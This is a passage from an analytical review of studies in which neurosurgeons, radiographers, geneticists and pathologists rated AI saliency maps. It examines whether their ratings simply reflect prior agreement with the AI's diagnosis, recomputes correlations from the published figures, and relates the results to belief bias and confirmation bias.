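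The surgeons' average trust rating, converted to a 0–10 scale, rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw the AI's test results. After all 25 scans the average was 6.6, but the ratings varied more, with the standard deviation up from 1.7 to 2.7. Experience with the predictions and maps apparently raised some surgeons' trust and lowered others'. These changes can't be attributed to the maps alone, since the surgeons also saw the predictions.

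### Ratings and agreement, scan by scan

Jin and colleagues tested whether disagreement was associated with wanting a map, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test of whether it was associated with a lower map rating. The supplement lists surgeons' accuracy and the average map rating for every scan, which is enough for a rough check. The correlations below are new calculations from those figures, not results the team reported.

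The calculation needs the share of surgeons who initially agreed with the AI on each scan, $a_i$. With only two possible grades, this follows from their unaided accuracy:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy}_i & \text{if the AI was right} \\ 100 - \text{accuracy}_i & \text{if the AI was wrong} \end{cases}$$

On case 212, for example, 83% of surgeons graded the tumour correctly without help. The other 17% gave the same wrong grade as the AI.

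| Scan | AI's grade | AI right? | Initial agreement | Average map rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 099 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 19% | 3.90 |
| 063 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 48% | 6.10 |
| 070 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 80% | 6.90 |
| 094 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 81% | 6.39 |
| 060 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 90% | 6.38 |
| 112 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 94% | 6.93 |
| 114 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 94% | 6.55 |
| 056 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 97% | 7.27 |
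| 075 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 97% | 6.61 |
| 076 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 97% | 6.52 |
| 053 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 100% | 7.20 |
| 064 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 100% | 6.93 |
| 093 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 100% | 7.13 |
| 116 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 100% | 6.66 |
| 208 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 100% | 6.79 |
| 221 | Glioblastoma | Yes | 100% | 7.23 |
| 270 | Glioblastoma | No (label in doubt) | 100% | 6.65 |
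| 171 | Lower grade | No | 17% | 5.07 |
| 212 | Lower grade | No | 17% | 4.13 |
| 277 | Lower grade | Yes | 42% | 6.13 |
| 280 | Lower grade | Yes | 84% | 5.74 |
| 289 | Lower grade | Yes | 86% | 5.50 |
| 325 | Lower grade | Yes | 87% | 3.13 |
| 269 | Lower grade | Yes | 97% | 5.63 |
| 264 | Lower grade | Yes | 100% | 5.29 |

Write $m_i$ for the average map rating of scan $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar m$ for the averages of the two columns. The correlation is then

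$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the ratings rise with agreement along a perfectly straight line and 0 if there is no straight-line relation.

| Scans included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.60 |
| All except 099 | 24 | 0.51 |
| AI said glioblastoma | 17 | 0.89 |
| The same, without 099 | 16 | 0.62 |
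| The same, without 099 and 063 | 15 | 0.41 |
| AI said lower grade | 8 | 0.10 |
| The same, without 325 | 7 | 0.51 |

Over all 25 scans, maps got higher ratings where more surgeons had initially agreed with the AI. The correlation was 0.89 among scans that the AI called glioblastoma, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Case 099 lies so far from the others that it alone supplies about three-quarters of the correlation's numerator, and nearly all the surgeons agreed with the AI on most of the remaining scans. The eight lower-grade scans are too few to establish much, and leaving out one of them raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.51.

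Part of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the two groups of scans. When the AI predicted glioblastoma, an average of 88% of surgeons initially agreed, and the maps received an average rating of 6.60. When it predicted a lower-grade tumour, the averages were 66% and 5.08. Glioblastomas often have a bright rim that a map can highlight, so surgeons might rate those maps higher whether or not they agreed with the prediction.

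The calculation also uses averages, so it doesn't show that the surgeons who agreed with the AI were the ones who gave high ratings. On case 063, 15 surgeons initially agreed with the AI and 16 disagreed. If those who agreed rated the map higher, the map couldn't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same one. The published tables don't report the two groups' ratings separately.

### Cases 099, 212 and 270

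In case 099, the surgeons' ratings of the map followed their own opinion of the tumour rather than whether the AI was right. The AI correctly called it a glioblastoma, but 25 of the 31 surgeons first called it lower grade. The surgeons gave the map an average rating of 3.90, lower than they gave the map for either of the two wrong predictions that most of them rejected. Even so, the number who agreed with the AI rose from 6 to 11 after they saw its prediction, and to 13 after they saw the map.

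In case 212, the AI wrongly classified the tumour as lower grade. Of the 30 surgeons, 25 disagreed with it, and the saliency map's average rating was 4.13. These results fit two explanations equally well. Surgeons may have noticed that the map was bad, or they may have marked it down because they rejected the grade.

Comparing the map for case 212 with two others slightly favours the second explanation. Jin and colleagues printed the maps for cases 056, 212 and 270, and they note that all three highlight only part of the tumour's bright edge. Surgeons gave the maps for cases 056 and 270 average ratings of 7.27 and 6.65, and nearly all of them had agreed with the AI on those scans. A surgeon who called case 212 a glioblastoma because of its bright edge could fairly have said that the highlighted area matched her clinical judgment. The low average for that map suggests that many surgeons rated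 it lower because they disagreed with the AI's grade. The maps differ in other ways too, which may also have affected the ratings.

However, agreement with the AI can't fully explain the ratings. In case 325, the AI correctly predicted a lower grade, and 87% of surgeons agreed before seeing its answer. Yet surgeons gave the map an average rating of 3.13, the lowest in the study. It had coloured areas outside the tumour, which surgeons evidently noticed and disliked even when they shared the diagnosis. In case 277, only 42% initially agreed with the AI, but the map's average rating of 6.13 was the highest for any lower-grade prediction.

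Case 270 seems at first to be the counterpart of case 099. The AI diagnosed a glioblastoma, all 29 surgeons who read the case agreed at every stage, and the map's average rating was 6.65. According to the dataset, that diagnosis was wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) describes plausible explanations of wrong predictions as misleading, because they can persuade users to trust an error. Case 270 would be the clearest example in this study.

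However, the dataset's label may be wrong. In a note at the end of the supplement, Jin and colleagues point out that the tumour has the irregular shape, bright rim and apparently dead core of a glioblastoma. They suggest that it may still be a lower-grade tumour, that the dataset may contain a labelling error, or that the biopsy may have missed the most aggressive tissue. They can't check, because the scan is anonymous. When they repeated their main tests with the label changed, the conclusions about accuracy stayed the same.

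If the label is wrong, the AI was right on 23 of the 25 scans, and of the 39 initial readings in which surgeon and AI were both counted as wrong, 29 were right. The acceptance figures would not change, because nobody disagreed with the AI on that scan, and neither would the correlations, because they use agreement with the AI rather than correctness. But the study would lose its only example of a well-rated map on a wrong prediction. Most surgeons rejected the two remaining wrong predictions, 171 and 212, so neither can show how surgeons rate a map when they share the AI's mistake. Case 099 would still show that surgeons can rate a map poorly when the AI is right.

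### What surgeons said about the maps

The five interviewees (N1 to N5) said they used the maps to decide how seriously to take the AI. Jin and colleagues had seen the same habit in the 2022 survey, where doctors tended to assume that a map was completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked.

An implausible map could strengthen a neurosurgeon's disagreement with the AI. N5 felt "more confident in disagreeing with the AI" when the map had little in common with the features N5 thought important. N3 disagreed with the AI twice and kept the original grade both times, calling the maps useless. N1 would reject a prediction based on areas outside the tumour even if it turned out to be correct. Seeing such a map lowered N1's trust in that model but raised N1's trust in AI generally, because it showed that a doctor could catch a model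 relying on the wrong areas.

When a saliency map highlighted the same features N5 had relied on but the AI gave a different grade, N5 usually kept their original grade. A surgeon who does this could rate the map highly and still reject the prediction. N5's reasoning was sensible, because a map that marks a tumour's edge doesn't show why that edge should mean one grade rather than the other.

N5 reported often changing a grade when a map pointed to something N5 had missed. N4 also reported changing a grade after going back to the highlighted areas, and others mentioned small secondary tumours that a quick reader might overlook. In these accounts acceptance followed the map, so a high rating afterwards would reflect the map's usefulness. But the whole group of surgeons made only eight switches to the AI's grade after seeing a map, so either such changes were rarer than N5 remembered or N5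 made several of the eight.

Surgeons also struggled to work out what the colour meant. N3 wondered whether a highlighted patch marked dead tissue in the tumour's core, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue had no colour. N2 could see which spots the map highlighted but not why they mattered. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025), which looks back on the study, illustrates this difficulty with the map for case 221. The surgeons had given that map an average score of 7.23, the second-highest in the study. They had all given the tumour the same grade as the AI, and they apparently scored a map highly if it highlighted the right part of a tumour, whether or not they could tell what the model had found there.

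### Anchoring and other limits

The researchers' main caveat about the maps is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first answer. Surgeons saw a map only after they had graded the tumour twice and learned the AI's grade. Those who then kept their answer may have found the map unpersuasive, or they may have been reluctant to change again. Jin and colleagues can't separate these possibilities, and they propose comparing surgeons who see the map first with surgeons who see the prediction first.

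Anchoring may have affected the ratings as well, because surgeons rated each map straight after giving their third grade.

The team recruited only 35 participants, all through its own professional contacts. None were radiologists, the doctors who routinely read such scans. The researchers considered the sample too small for a regression to identify which characteristics went with improved performance. The surgeons also worked without the patient's age, symptoms or history, which they would have in a clinic. That information might have settled some disagreements before the surgeons saw a map, or given them firmer grounds for keeping their own grade.

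## Studies of radiographers and other specialists

Unlike the neurosurgeons, the 12 reporting radiographers in the 2024 study by Rainey and colleagues judged each saliency map before they saw the AI's diagnosis. They often disputed the highlighted areas but mostly agreed with the diagnosis once they saw it.

### Twelve reporting radiographers

Twelve radiographers, three each from England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, read X-rays from MURA, a public collection of upper-limb images from Stanford Hospital. The team discarded poor-quality images and those showing surgical hardware, then chose 30 examinations, each with at least two images. All twelve radiographers read the same six examinations. The team split the other 24 into two sets of 12, and five radiographers read one set while seven read the other. Each radiographer therefore read 18 examinations, for a total of 216 readings.

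The AI, a convolutional neural network, estimated the probability of an abnormality on each image and classified the examination as "pathology" if the average exceeded 0.5. The team calls the maps Grad-CAM but cites a co-author's earlier technique, CLEAR, for how it made them, so it isn't certain which method the radiographers were judging.

| | Full agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement |
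|---|---|---|---|
| With the map (144 judgments of single images) | 32 (22%) | 46 (32%) | 66 (46%) |
| With the verdict (216 readings of whole examinations) | 147 (68%) | 46 (21%) | 23 (11%) |

The team compares the 66 disagreements with the map to the radiographers' majority diagnosis, which matched the AI's verdict in 26 of the 30 examinations (87%). In three of the other four, the AI reported pathology that most radiographers did not see, and in the fourth it missed pathology that most of them did see. A majority figure leaves out the radiographers who were outvoted, so the individual readings in the table make a fairer comparison. Those readings still show a wide gap between agreement with the verdict and agreement with the map, partly because the verdict row includes normal examinations, where there was no location to dispute. It is also unclear what partial agreement with a yes-or-no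 verdict means, though those readers may have seen pathology on some of the images and not on others.

The radiographers rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5 after each map and again after each verdict. They trusted the AI more when they agreed with the map, with a Spearman correlation of magnitude 0.58. The correlation between trust and agreement with the verdict was smaller, at 0.37. Spearman's method correlates the ranks of the answers, which suits scales whose steps may not be equal.

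The paper prints both figures with a minus sign because of how the team coded the answers. Full agreement was 1, partial agreement 2 and disagreement 3, so a higher number meant less agreement. If $a$ is the code and $t$ the trust rating, turning the scale round changes only the sign:

$$r_s(4 - a,\ t) = -\,r_s(a,\ t)$$

The correlation with trust was higher for maps (0.58) than for verdicts (0.37), but this could be due to how trust was rated and doesn't necessarily mean that maps matter more. A radiographer said whether a map matched her marks and immediately afterwards rated her trust for the same image. The later trust rating covered a whole examination, with several maps and a verdict, so a poor map could have lowered it even if she agreed with the verdict. The team did not test whether the two correlations differed.

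The team related radiographers' agreement with the maps and their agreement with the diagnoses to trust, but did not report any link between the two kinds of agreement. The study therefore can't show whether radiographers who agreed with a diagnosis also tended to agree with its map, although the team collected the answers needed to find out.

When asked whether the AI would change their minds, the radiographers answered "yes" in 2 of the 216 readings, "maybe" in 35 and "no" in 179. Even if both "yes" answers came from the 23 readings with no agreement, the acceptance rate would be only 9%. Trust did not predict switching (correlation −0.009, p = 0.90), but two "yes" answers are too few to test the relationship well.

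### How solid the correlations are

The correlations treat repeated answers from 12 people as if each came from a different person. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes this as a widespread practice that often gives erroneous results. Suppose one radiographer always says that the map matches her marks and always rates her trust at 4, while another always says that it doesn't match and always rates her trust at 1. Neither woman's trust depends on the map, but if a researcher pools their answers, agreement and trust are perfectly correlated. Some of the 0.58 could come from such differences between raters.

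Pooling also makes results look too precise. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example in which two rats are each measured ten times to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027. The correct analysis, with a sample size of two, gives 0.287. Twelve radiographers are a larger sample, but the p-values below 0.01 for trust and agreement are still too low.

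Rainey's team justified the pooling by saying that participants had responded similarly. It cited Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several readers (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.58 and 0.41 for the two larger sets, and only 0.23 for the six examinations that everyone read. Values that low show considerable disagreement about the diagnoses, and they do not measure whether participants used the trust scale in the same way.

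The paper also gives a puzzling sample size of 645 for the map correlation, although only 144 judgments remained after the team removed the "No pathology" answers. Examinations averaged about three images each, so 645 is probably the total number of images shown across all readers. If the "No pathology" answers were included in the calculation under a separate code, the correlation of 0.58 would partly reflect the difference in trust between images that looked normal and images that didn't. If they were left out, the printed sample size is wrong.

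Several percentages also don't match their counts. The 147 readings in full agreement with the verdict are 68.1% of 216, but the paper prints 66.9%. It gives the two changes of mind as 1.1% in one place and 0.7% in another, when the correct figure is 0.9%. These errors are too small to alter any conclusion, but the counts are safer to quote than the percentages.

A more serious problem is that the team took the radiographers' own majority diagnosis as the truth. The 26 matches in 30 examinations therefore measure agreement, not the AI's accuracy, and the study can't show whether a refusal to switch was sensible or stubborn. The team wrote that no established diagnoses were available for its images, but an outside reference seems to have existed. Rainey's team drew the images from a validation set described in *MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which contains 1,199 examinations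 that radiologists had labelled normal or abnormal. *Automating Abnormality Detection in Musculoskeletal Radiographs through Deep Learning* (2020) reports its results on this validation set because it is public, while the separate test set is not.

The MURA labels would have been an imperfect reference standard. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports a radiologist's check of 714 MURA examinations, in which the labels were correct for 80% of the abnormal examinations and 75% of the normal ones. They marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. The labels also don't record where an abnormality is, so they couldn't have been used to check whether the saliency maps marked the right place.

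The radiographers rated image quality too, after the team's pilot readers had complained about it. (MURA's creators had shrunk the images considerably before releasing them.) Better quality went with more trust (0.26) and with more agreement with the verdict (0.27), and all four examinations on which the majority and the AI differed were below average in quality. A blurred X-ray might therefore lower both trust and agreement and create a correlation between them. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for quality:

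$$\frac{0.369 - 0.256 \times 0.268}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.256^2)(1 - 0.268^2)}} \approx 0.32$$

This new calculation from the published figures suggests that image quality explains little of the original 0.37. But readers rated quality last, so some may have marked it down because they had disagreed with the AI. The same check isn't possible for the 0.58 because the team doesn't report the correlation between quality and agreement with the map.

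### Students and radiographers with a poor AI

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Both studies belong to the doctoral project that Rainey (2023) describes in *Artificial intelligence in radiographic image interpretation*. The study published second took place first, in 2021.

This time the researchers had an outside reference, the consensus of three to five professional reports on each examination. They used 21 upper-limb examinations from an Australian hospital and gave each participant three at random. The AI had done well on images from its own collection but was right on only 12 of these 21 (57%), and it gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Participants diagnosed each image, saw the AI's saliency map for it and diagnosed it again. After the last image, they saw the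 AI's diagnosis for the whole examination and its percentage confidence, then gave a final diagnosis.

| Average accuracy | Before any AI output | After the map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Students, all examinations | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
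| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Radiographers, all examinations | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |

The maps helped very little. On examinations with pathology, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the maps (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's verdict. Participants had to interpret each map before they knew which verdict it explained, so the result doesn't show that the maps would reduce accuracy if shown together with the verdict.

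The gain after the verdict is harder to interpret than it appears from the table, because the first two diagnoses concerned single images and the last concerned the whole examination. A fracture can be clear on one view and invisible on another, so someone who had seen every view would probably do better even without a verdict. Participants also gave a diagnosis after seeing all the images again but before the verdict. This would have been the natural baseline, but the team left those answers out of its analysis.

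Students said they changed their minds after 23.5% of maps and 32.7% of verdicts, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified radiographers. These are shares of all responses, not acceptance rates. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and last diagnosis by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. This suggests overreliance in both groups, although the change from single images to whole examinations also affects the comparison.

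Average trust fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. The ratings given after each examination averaged 3.5 for students and 3.0 for radiographers, but participants gave them after seeing both the maps and the verdict, so nobody can attribute the loss of trust to one or the other. About a fifth of the students and a smaller share of the radiographers gave no final rating, which may have shifted the averages. The researchers did not ask how well the maps fitted participants' judgment, so the study has no map rating to compare with switching.

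### Geneticists reading faces

Specialists use photographs to help diagnose genetic syndromes that give a child recognisable facial features. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to sort 18 photographs into five syndromes or "unaffected". The geneticists diagnosed each photograph unaided, then saw the AI's probabilities and diagnosed it again. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed, while the other 18 saw only the probabilities. The team chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 12 and wrong on six.

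Neither radiography study had such a comparison group. The researchers scored each pair of diagnoses as +1 if the geneticist changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one, −1 if she changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

| Average change | Probabilities only | Probabilities and map |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, AI right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Diagnosis, AI wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
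| Confidence, AI right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

When the AI was right, a change to the right answer (a score of +1) meant accepting the AI's diagnosis. These changes outnumbered moves away from the right answer by 19 per 100 readings without a map and 15 with one, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, both groups lost about 20 right answers per 100 readings, so the maps did not visibly protect against bad advice. Geneticists who had seen a map became somewhat less confident in those cases. Sümer and colleagues suggest that the maps made them more critical, but acknowledge large uncertainty.

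The geneticists rated the usefulness of each kind of output from −2 to 2. Those who saw every kind of output rated the probabilities 0.54 on average and the saliency maps −0.44, and 36% of the map ratings were −2. As in the study by Kayser and colleagues, these ratings measure usefulness, not plausibility.

Higher usefulness ratings for the map were associated with greater improvement in diagnosis, but the correlation was only 0.15. Its p-value of 0.022 depends on treating about 230 answers from 13 people as independent. Sümer and colleagues did not relate the map ratings to acceptance itself. Improvement doesn't measure acceptance, because a geneticist who switches to the AI's answer scores +1 if the switch corrects a mistake and −1 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

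Geneticists who found the AI's probabilities useful also tended to find the map useful (0.38). Their view of the prediction may have affected their view of the map, or some of them may have given high ratings to everything. We can't tell which from the pooled figure.

A saliency map can highlight a genuine sign of disease without helping clinicians, as happened with one photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome. The AI gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, but the map highlighted the child's eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. The diagnoses of the geneticists who saw the map worsened more than those of the comparison group. An expert on the research team suggested that the map may have distracted clinicians because many don't know about the eyebrow sign. The team chose this example because the two groups differed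 so much on it, so it should be treated only as an illustration.

### Pathologists grading prostate cancer

Manz and colleagues asked 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg to compare five kinds of map on slides of prostate tissue. The AI had assigned Gleason grades, which describe how a prostate cancer grows and range from 3 to 5 in current practice. Each pathologist completed between one and five evaluations, for a total of 44 across ten slides. They rated all five kinds of map from 1 to 5 for each slide they evaluated.

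Grad-CAM++ did best. It is a refinement of Grad-CAM that better handles images containing several instances of the same object. Its average rating for how well the marked areas matched the regions of interest was 3.95, compared with 3.30 for plain gradient maps. The pathologists ranked it first in 66% of evaluations and most often ranked ordinary Grad-CAM second.

The five maps for a slide explained the same prediction, so these differences can't come from whether the pathologists agreed with it. They were evidently responding to the maps themselves, perhaps more to their appearance than their content, since both favourites colour broad regions and the other three produce fine speckle. Grad-CAM came second even though the researchers discovered that one of its two displays had been inverted and highlighted the wrong areas. The pathologists may not have relied on that display, however, because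 they could also consult the other one and preferred it in 33 of 44 evaluations.

The display participants preferred had a separate map for each Gleason grade, in the colours used for the grades, and left out areas where the AI gave that grade a probability below 0.3. It therefore showed much of the prediction as well as its explanation. Manz and colleagues noticed that participants found it hard to distinguish the AI's classification from the map explaining it. Pathologists who can't tell the two apart may be rating the classification when asked about the map.

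In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the maps were helpful, and in 27 they agreed that the maps made the AI more trustworthy. The team concludes from answers like these that explanations can increase acceptance. But the pathologists did not record their own grade before seeing the AI's, and the researchers did not ask them to accept or reject the AI's grade. The study also had no group without maps and did not relate the pathologists' opinions of the AI to their ratings of individual maps. The team selected slides on which the AI was generally accurate, so the results can't show how pathologists would rate maps of wrong predictions.

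### Where the studies agree and conflict

None of the four studies compares a clinician's rating of a saliency map with that clinician's acceptance of the prediction it explains. In each study, a different part of this comparison is either missing or unreported.

| Readers | Own diagnosis before AI output? | Question about the map | Evidence on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 reporting radiographers | Yes | Does it match the areas you marked? | Whether they would change their minds |
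| 94 students and radiographers | Yes | None about its fit | Reported changes of mind, and accuracy at three stages |
| 31 geneticists | Yes | Is it useful? (asked of 13) | Net changes between right and wrong diagnoses |
| 15 pathologists | No | Does it mark the regions of interest? | Opinions of the AI |

The reporting radiographers and the geneticists both viewed the AI's prediction more favourably than the map. Adding a map did not noticeably improve diagnoses in the two studies that measured this, and the neurosurgeons also gained little from their maps. The pathologists were much more positive about maps, but they viewed slides on which the AI did well, and their display incorporated its predictions.

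The findings conflict most on how often participants changed their minds. The reporting radiographers said they would do so in about 1% of readings, while the qualified radiographers in the earlier study reported doing so after 14% of the AI's saliency maps and 19% of its verdicts. Reporting radiographers have extra training in diagnosis and may have had more reason to keep their first answers. Participants in the earlier study could use any device, and 43% read the X-rays on a mobile phone, which may have made them less certain of what they saw. They also saw the AI's confidence level.

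The studies also conflict over experience. Qualified radiographers trusted the AI less than students did, whereas pathologists who examined prostate slides more often tended to find the AI's grades more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.63). Experienced readers may have been better at judging the AI's accuracy, since it was right on just over half of the radiographers' examinations and the pathologists saw only slides that it had graded well.

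## How to test whether ratings only reflect prior agreement

Suppose researchers record each doctor's diagnosis before and after showing the AI output, ask the doctor to rate how plausible each saliency map is, and find higher ratings where doctors agreed with the AI. This correlation could have at least six causes, which researchers can tell apart because they lead to different predictions.

| Why ratings and agreement might rise together | What we should see if this is the cause |
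|---|---|
| The question asks how well the map fits the doctor's own judgment, so it partly asks whether she agrees | The correlation weakens when the question asks only whether the map marks signs of the diagnosis the AI gave |
| A clear image is easy to diagnose and also easy to highlight | Maps of clear images get higher ratings even from doctors who disagree with the AI |
| Some diagnoses produce tidier maps and also more agreement | The correlation disappears among images that got the same AI diagnosis |
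| Some doctors agree often and score everything high | The correlation disappears when we compare each doctor's ratings only with her own |
| Agreeing with a diagnosis makes the evidence for it look better | Ratings of one map change when researchers change the diagnosis displayed beside it |
| A good map persuades doctors who disagreed | High ratings go with changes of mind after the map appears, and a meaningless map changes fewer minds |

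Ratings may have several causes at once. In the neurosurgeon study, maps for glioblastomas scored higher than maps for lower-grade tumours, and one surgeon gave every map a 10. The radiographers trusted the AI less on poor images, where they also agreed with it less.

Researchers can check some of these causes without a new experiment. Correlating ratings with the doctor's initial agreement rules out persuasion, because she had not yet seen the map. Comparing doctors who read the same image rules out the clarity of the image and the tidiness of the map, because they all saw the same ones. Comparing each doctor's ratings with her own average removes differences in how generously doctors rate. Any remaining correlation could come from the wording of the question or from the doctor's view of the diagnosis affecting her view of the map. Separating those two takes an experiment.

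### Belief bias in reasoning

Psychologists have long studied whether people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether a conclusion followed logically from a short passage. In one problem, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. Most students still accepted this second conclusion, which is true in real life.

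| Share accepting the conclusion | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Psychologists call this belief bias. It persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. The students accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones, so they weren't ignoring logic. But in the first experiment, validity raised acceptance of unbelievable conclusions by 38 percentage points and made no difference to acceptance of believable ones.

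Evans and colleagues suggest that people may uncritically accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They compare this to a 1979 finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross that people take research at face value when its results match their beliefs and criticise its methods when they don't.

In a rating study, the map corresponds to the argument and the AI's diagnosis to the conclusion. If doctors behave like the students, those who agree with the diagnosis will give good and bad maps similar ratings, and those who disagree will distinguish between them. This prediction is more specific than a correlation between agreement and ratings, and researchers can test it by showing both groups maps of known quality. The neurosurgeons don't fit the prediction perfectly, since most of them agreed with the AI on case 325 and still gave its map the lowest rating in the study.

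Later work disputes the explanation but not the effect. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compared selective checking with another possible explanation, that people misunderstand what "logically necessary" means. Some students may have accepted an invalid conclusion because it was consistent with the passage. Doctors could similarly take a saliency map that fits the diagnosis as proof of how the model reached it.

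*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses how long people inspect a problem to argue that they process belief and logic in parallel, then need extra time when the two conflict. If so, a doctor who agrees with the AI may still notice that its map is bad, and would then look at it for longer. Recording how long doctors look at each map would therefore help distinguish careless approval from a considered high rating.

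### Confirmation bias in clinical judgment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. The explanations were coloured dots on the cells the AI had detected and one example of each cell type. Participants saw no saliency maps and didn't rate the explanations.

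Let $b$ be a participant's first estimate, $a$ the AI's and $f$ the final one. The team looked at cases where all three were off in the same direction and the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points. The further the AI's estimate was from the participant's first one, the further the final estimate was from the AI's, with a slope of 0.61. This sounds like confirmation bias, but someone who always moved the same fraction $w$ of the way towards the AI would produce the same pattern:

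$$f = (1-w)\,b + w\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad f - a = (1-w)(b - a)$$

With $w = 0.39$, the slope is 0.61 however close the AI's advice is. (The paper subtracts $b$ from $a$, which would make this slope negative, so one of the signs is probably a slip.)

The team recognised the problem and fitted a second set of models to estimate how much weight participants gave to the AI's advice and to their own first estimate. When the advice was within 15 points of that estimate, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.60 and their own estimate 0.25. When it was further away, they gave the advice 0.43 and their own estimate 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the advice was close to their estimate (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

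These weights are evidence of confirmation bias, but weaker evidence than the team suggests. The team kept a close case only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, and it didn't apply that filter to the distant cases. Selecting cases by their outcome can change the weights. It is also hard to separate the influence of two nearly equal numbers. A simpler measure, the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that participants moved, differed much less between the two groups of cases (0.55 and 0.49). And an image with easily counted cells could bring the AI's and the pathologist's estimates closer together and make the pathologist more confident, without any bias.

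Rosbach and colleagues modelled their analysis on a 2024 study by Bashkirova and Krpan, which tested how psychologists responded to AI recommendations for triage rather than AI readings of images. The psychologists said they were more likely to accept a recommendation when it matched their own initial decision. Those who rated their own expertise higher were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their decision. It is hardly surprising that people say they would accept advice they already agree with, and such answers show initial agreement rather than acceptance.

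Rosbach's team also describes research by Wysocki and colleagues, which is more relevant to saliency maps because it involved explanations. Participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions, but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

Two more recent studies observed clinicians using AI. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians often became more confident in a treatment plan when the AI's information matched it. In many other cases, they agreed with the information but denied that it had influenced them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed developers who built a tool for assessing risk from video. The clinicians wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgment, so the developers added a timeline showing which moments the AI rated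 as riskier. A clinician and her colleague went straight to the last 30 seconds, which the AI had rated as higher risk, and compared what they saw with what it had detected.

This kind of timeline works much like a saliency map, but it highlights moments instead of regions. The clinicians judged the AI by how well it matched their own assessment.

### Hiding the diagnosis

In a blinded design, researchers hide the AI's diagnosis so that doctors can't judge the saliency map by it. Each doctor gives her own diagnosis, then sees the map and rates how well it marks the clinically important parts of the image. Researchers work out afterwards whether she agreed with the AI. If they show the diagnosis to a random half of the doctors and hide it from the rest, they can compare the correlation between agreement and ratings in the two groups. If the correlation appears only among doctors who see the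 diagnosis, clear images or tidy maps can't explain it, because both groups rate the same maps.

Showing clinicians the map first may help, even if they see the diagnosis afterwards. In the 1983 experiments, students explained their reasoning aloud. Lambell, Evans and Handley write in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that belief most influenced the students who mentioned the conclusion first, and that those who started with the premises reasoned better. But the students chose where to start, so better reasoners may have preferred to start with the premises.

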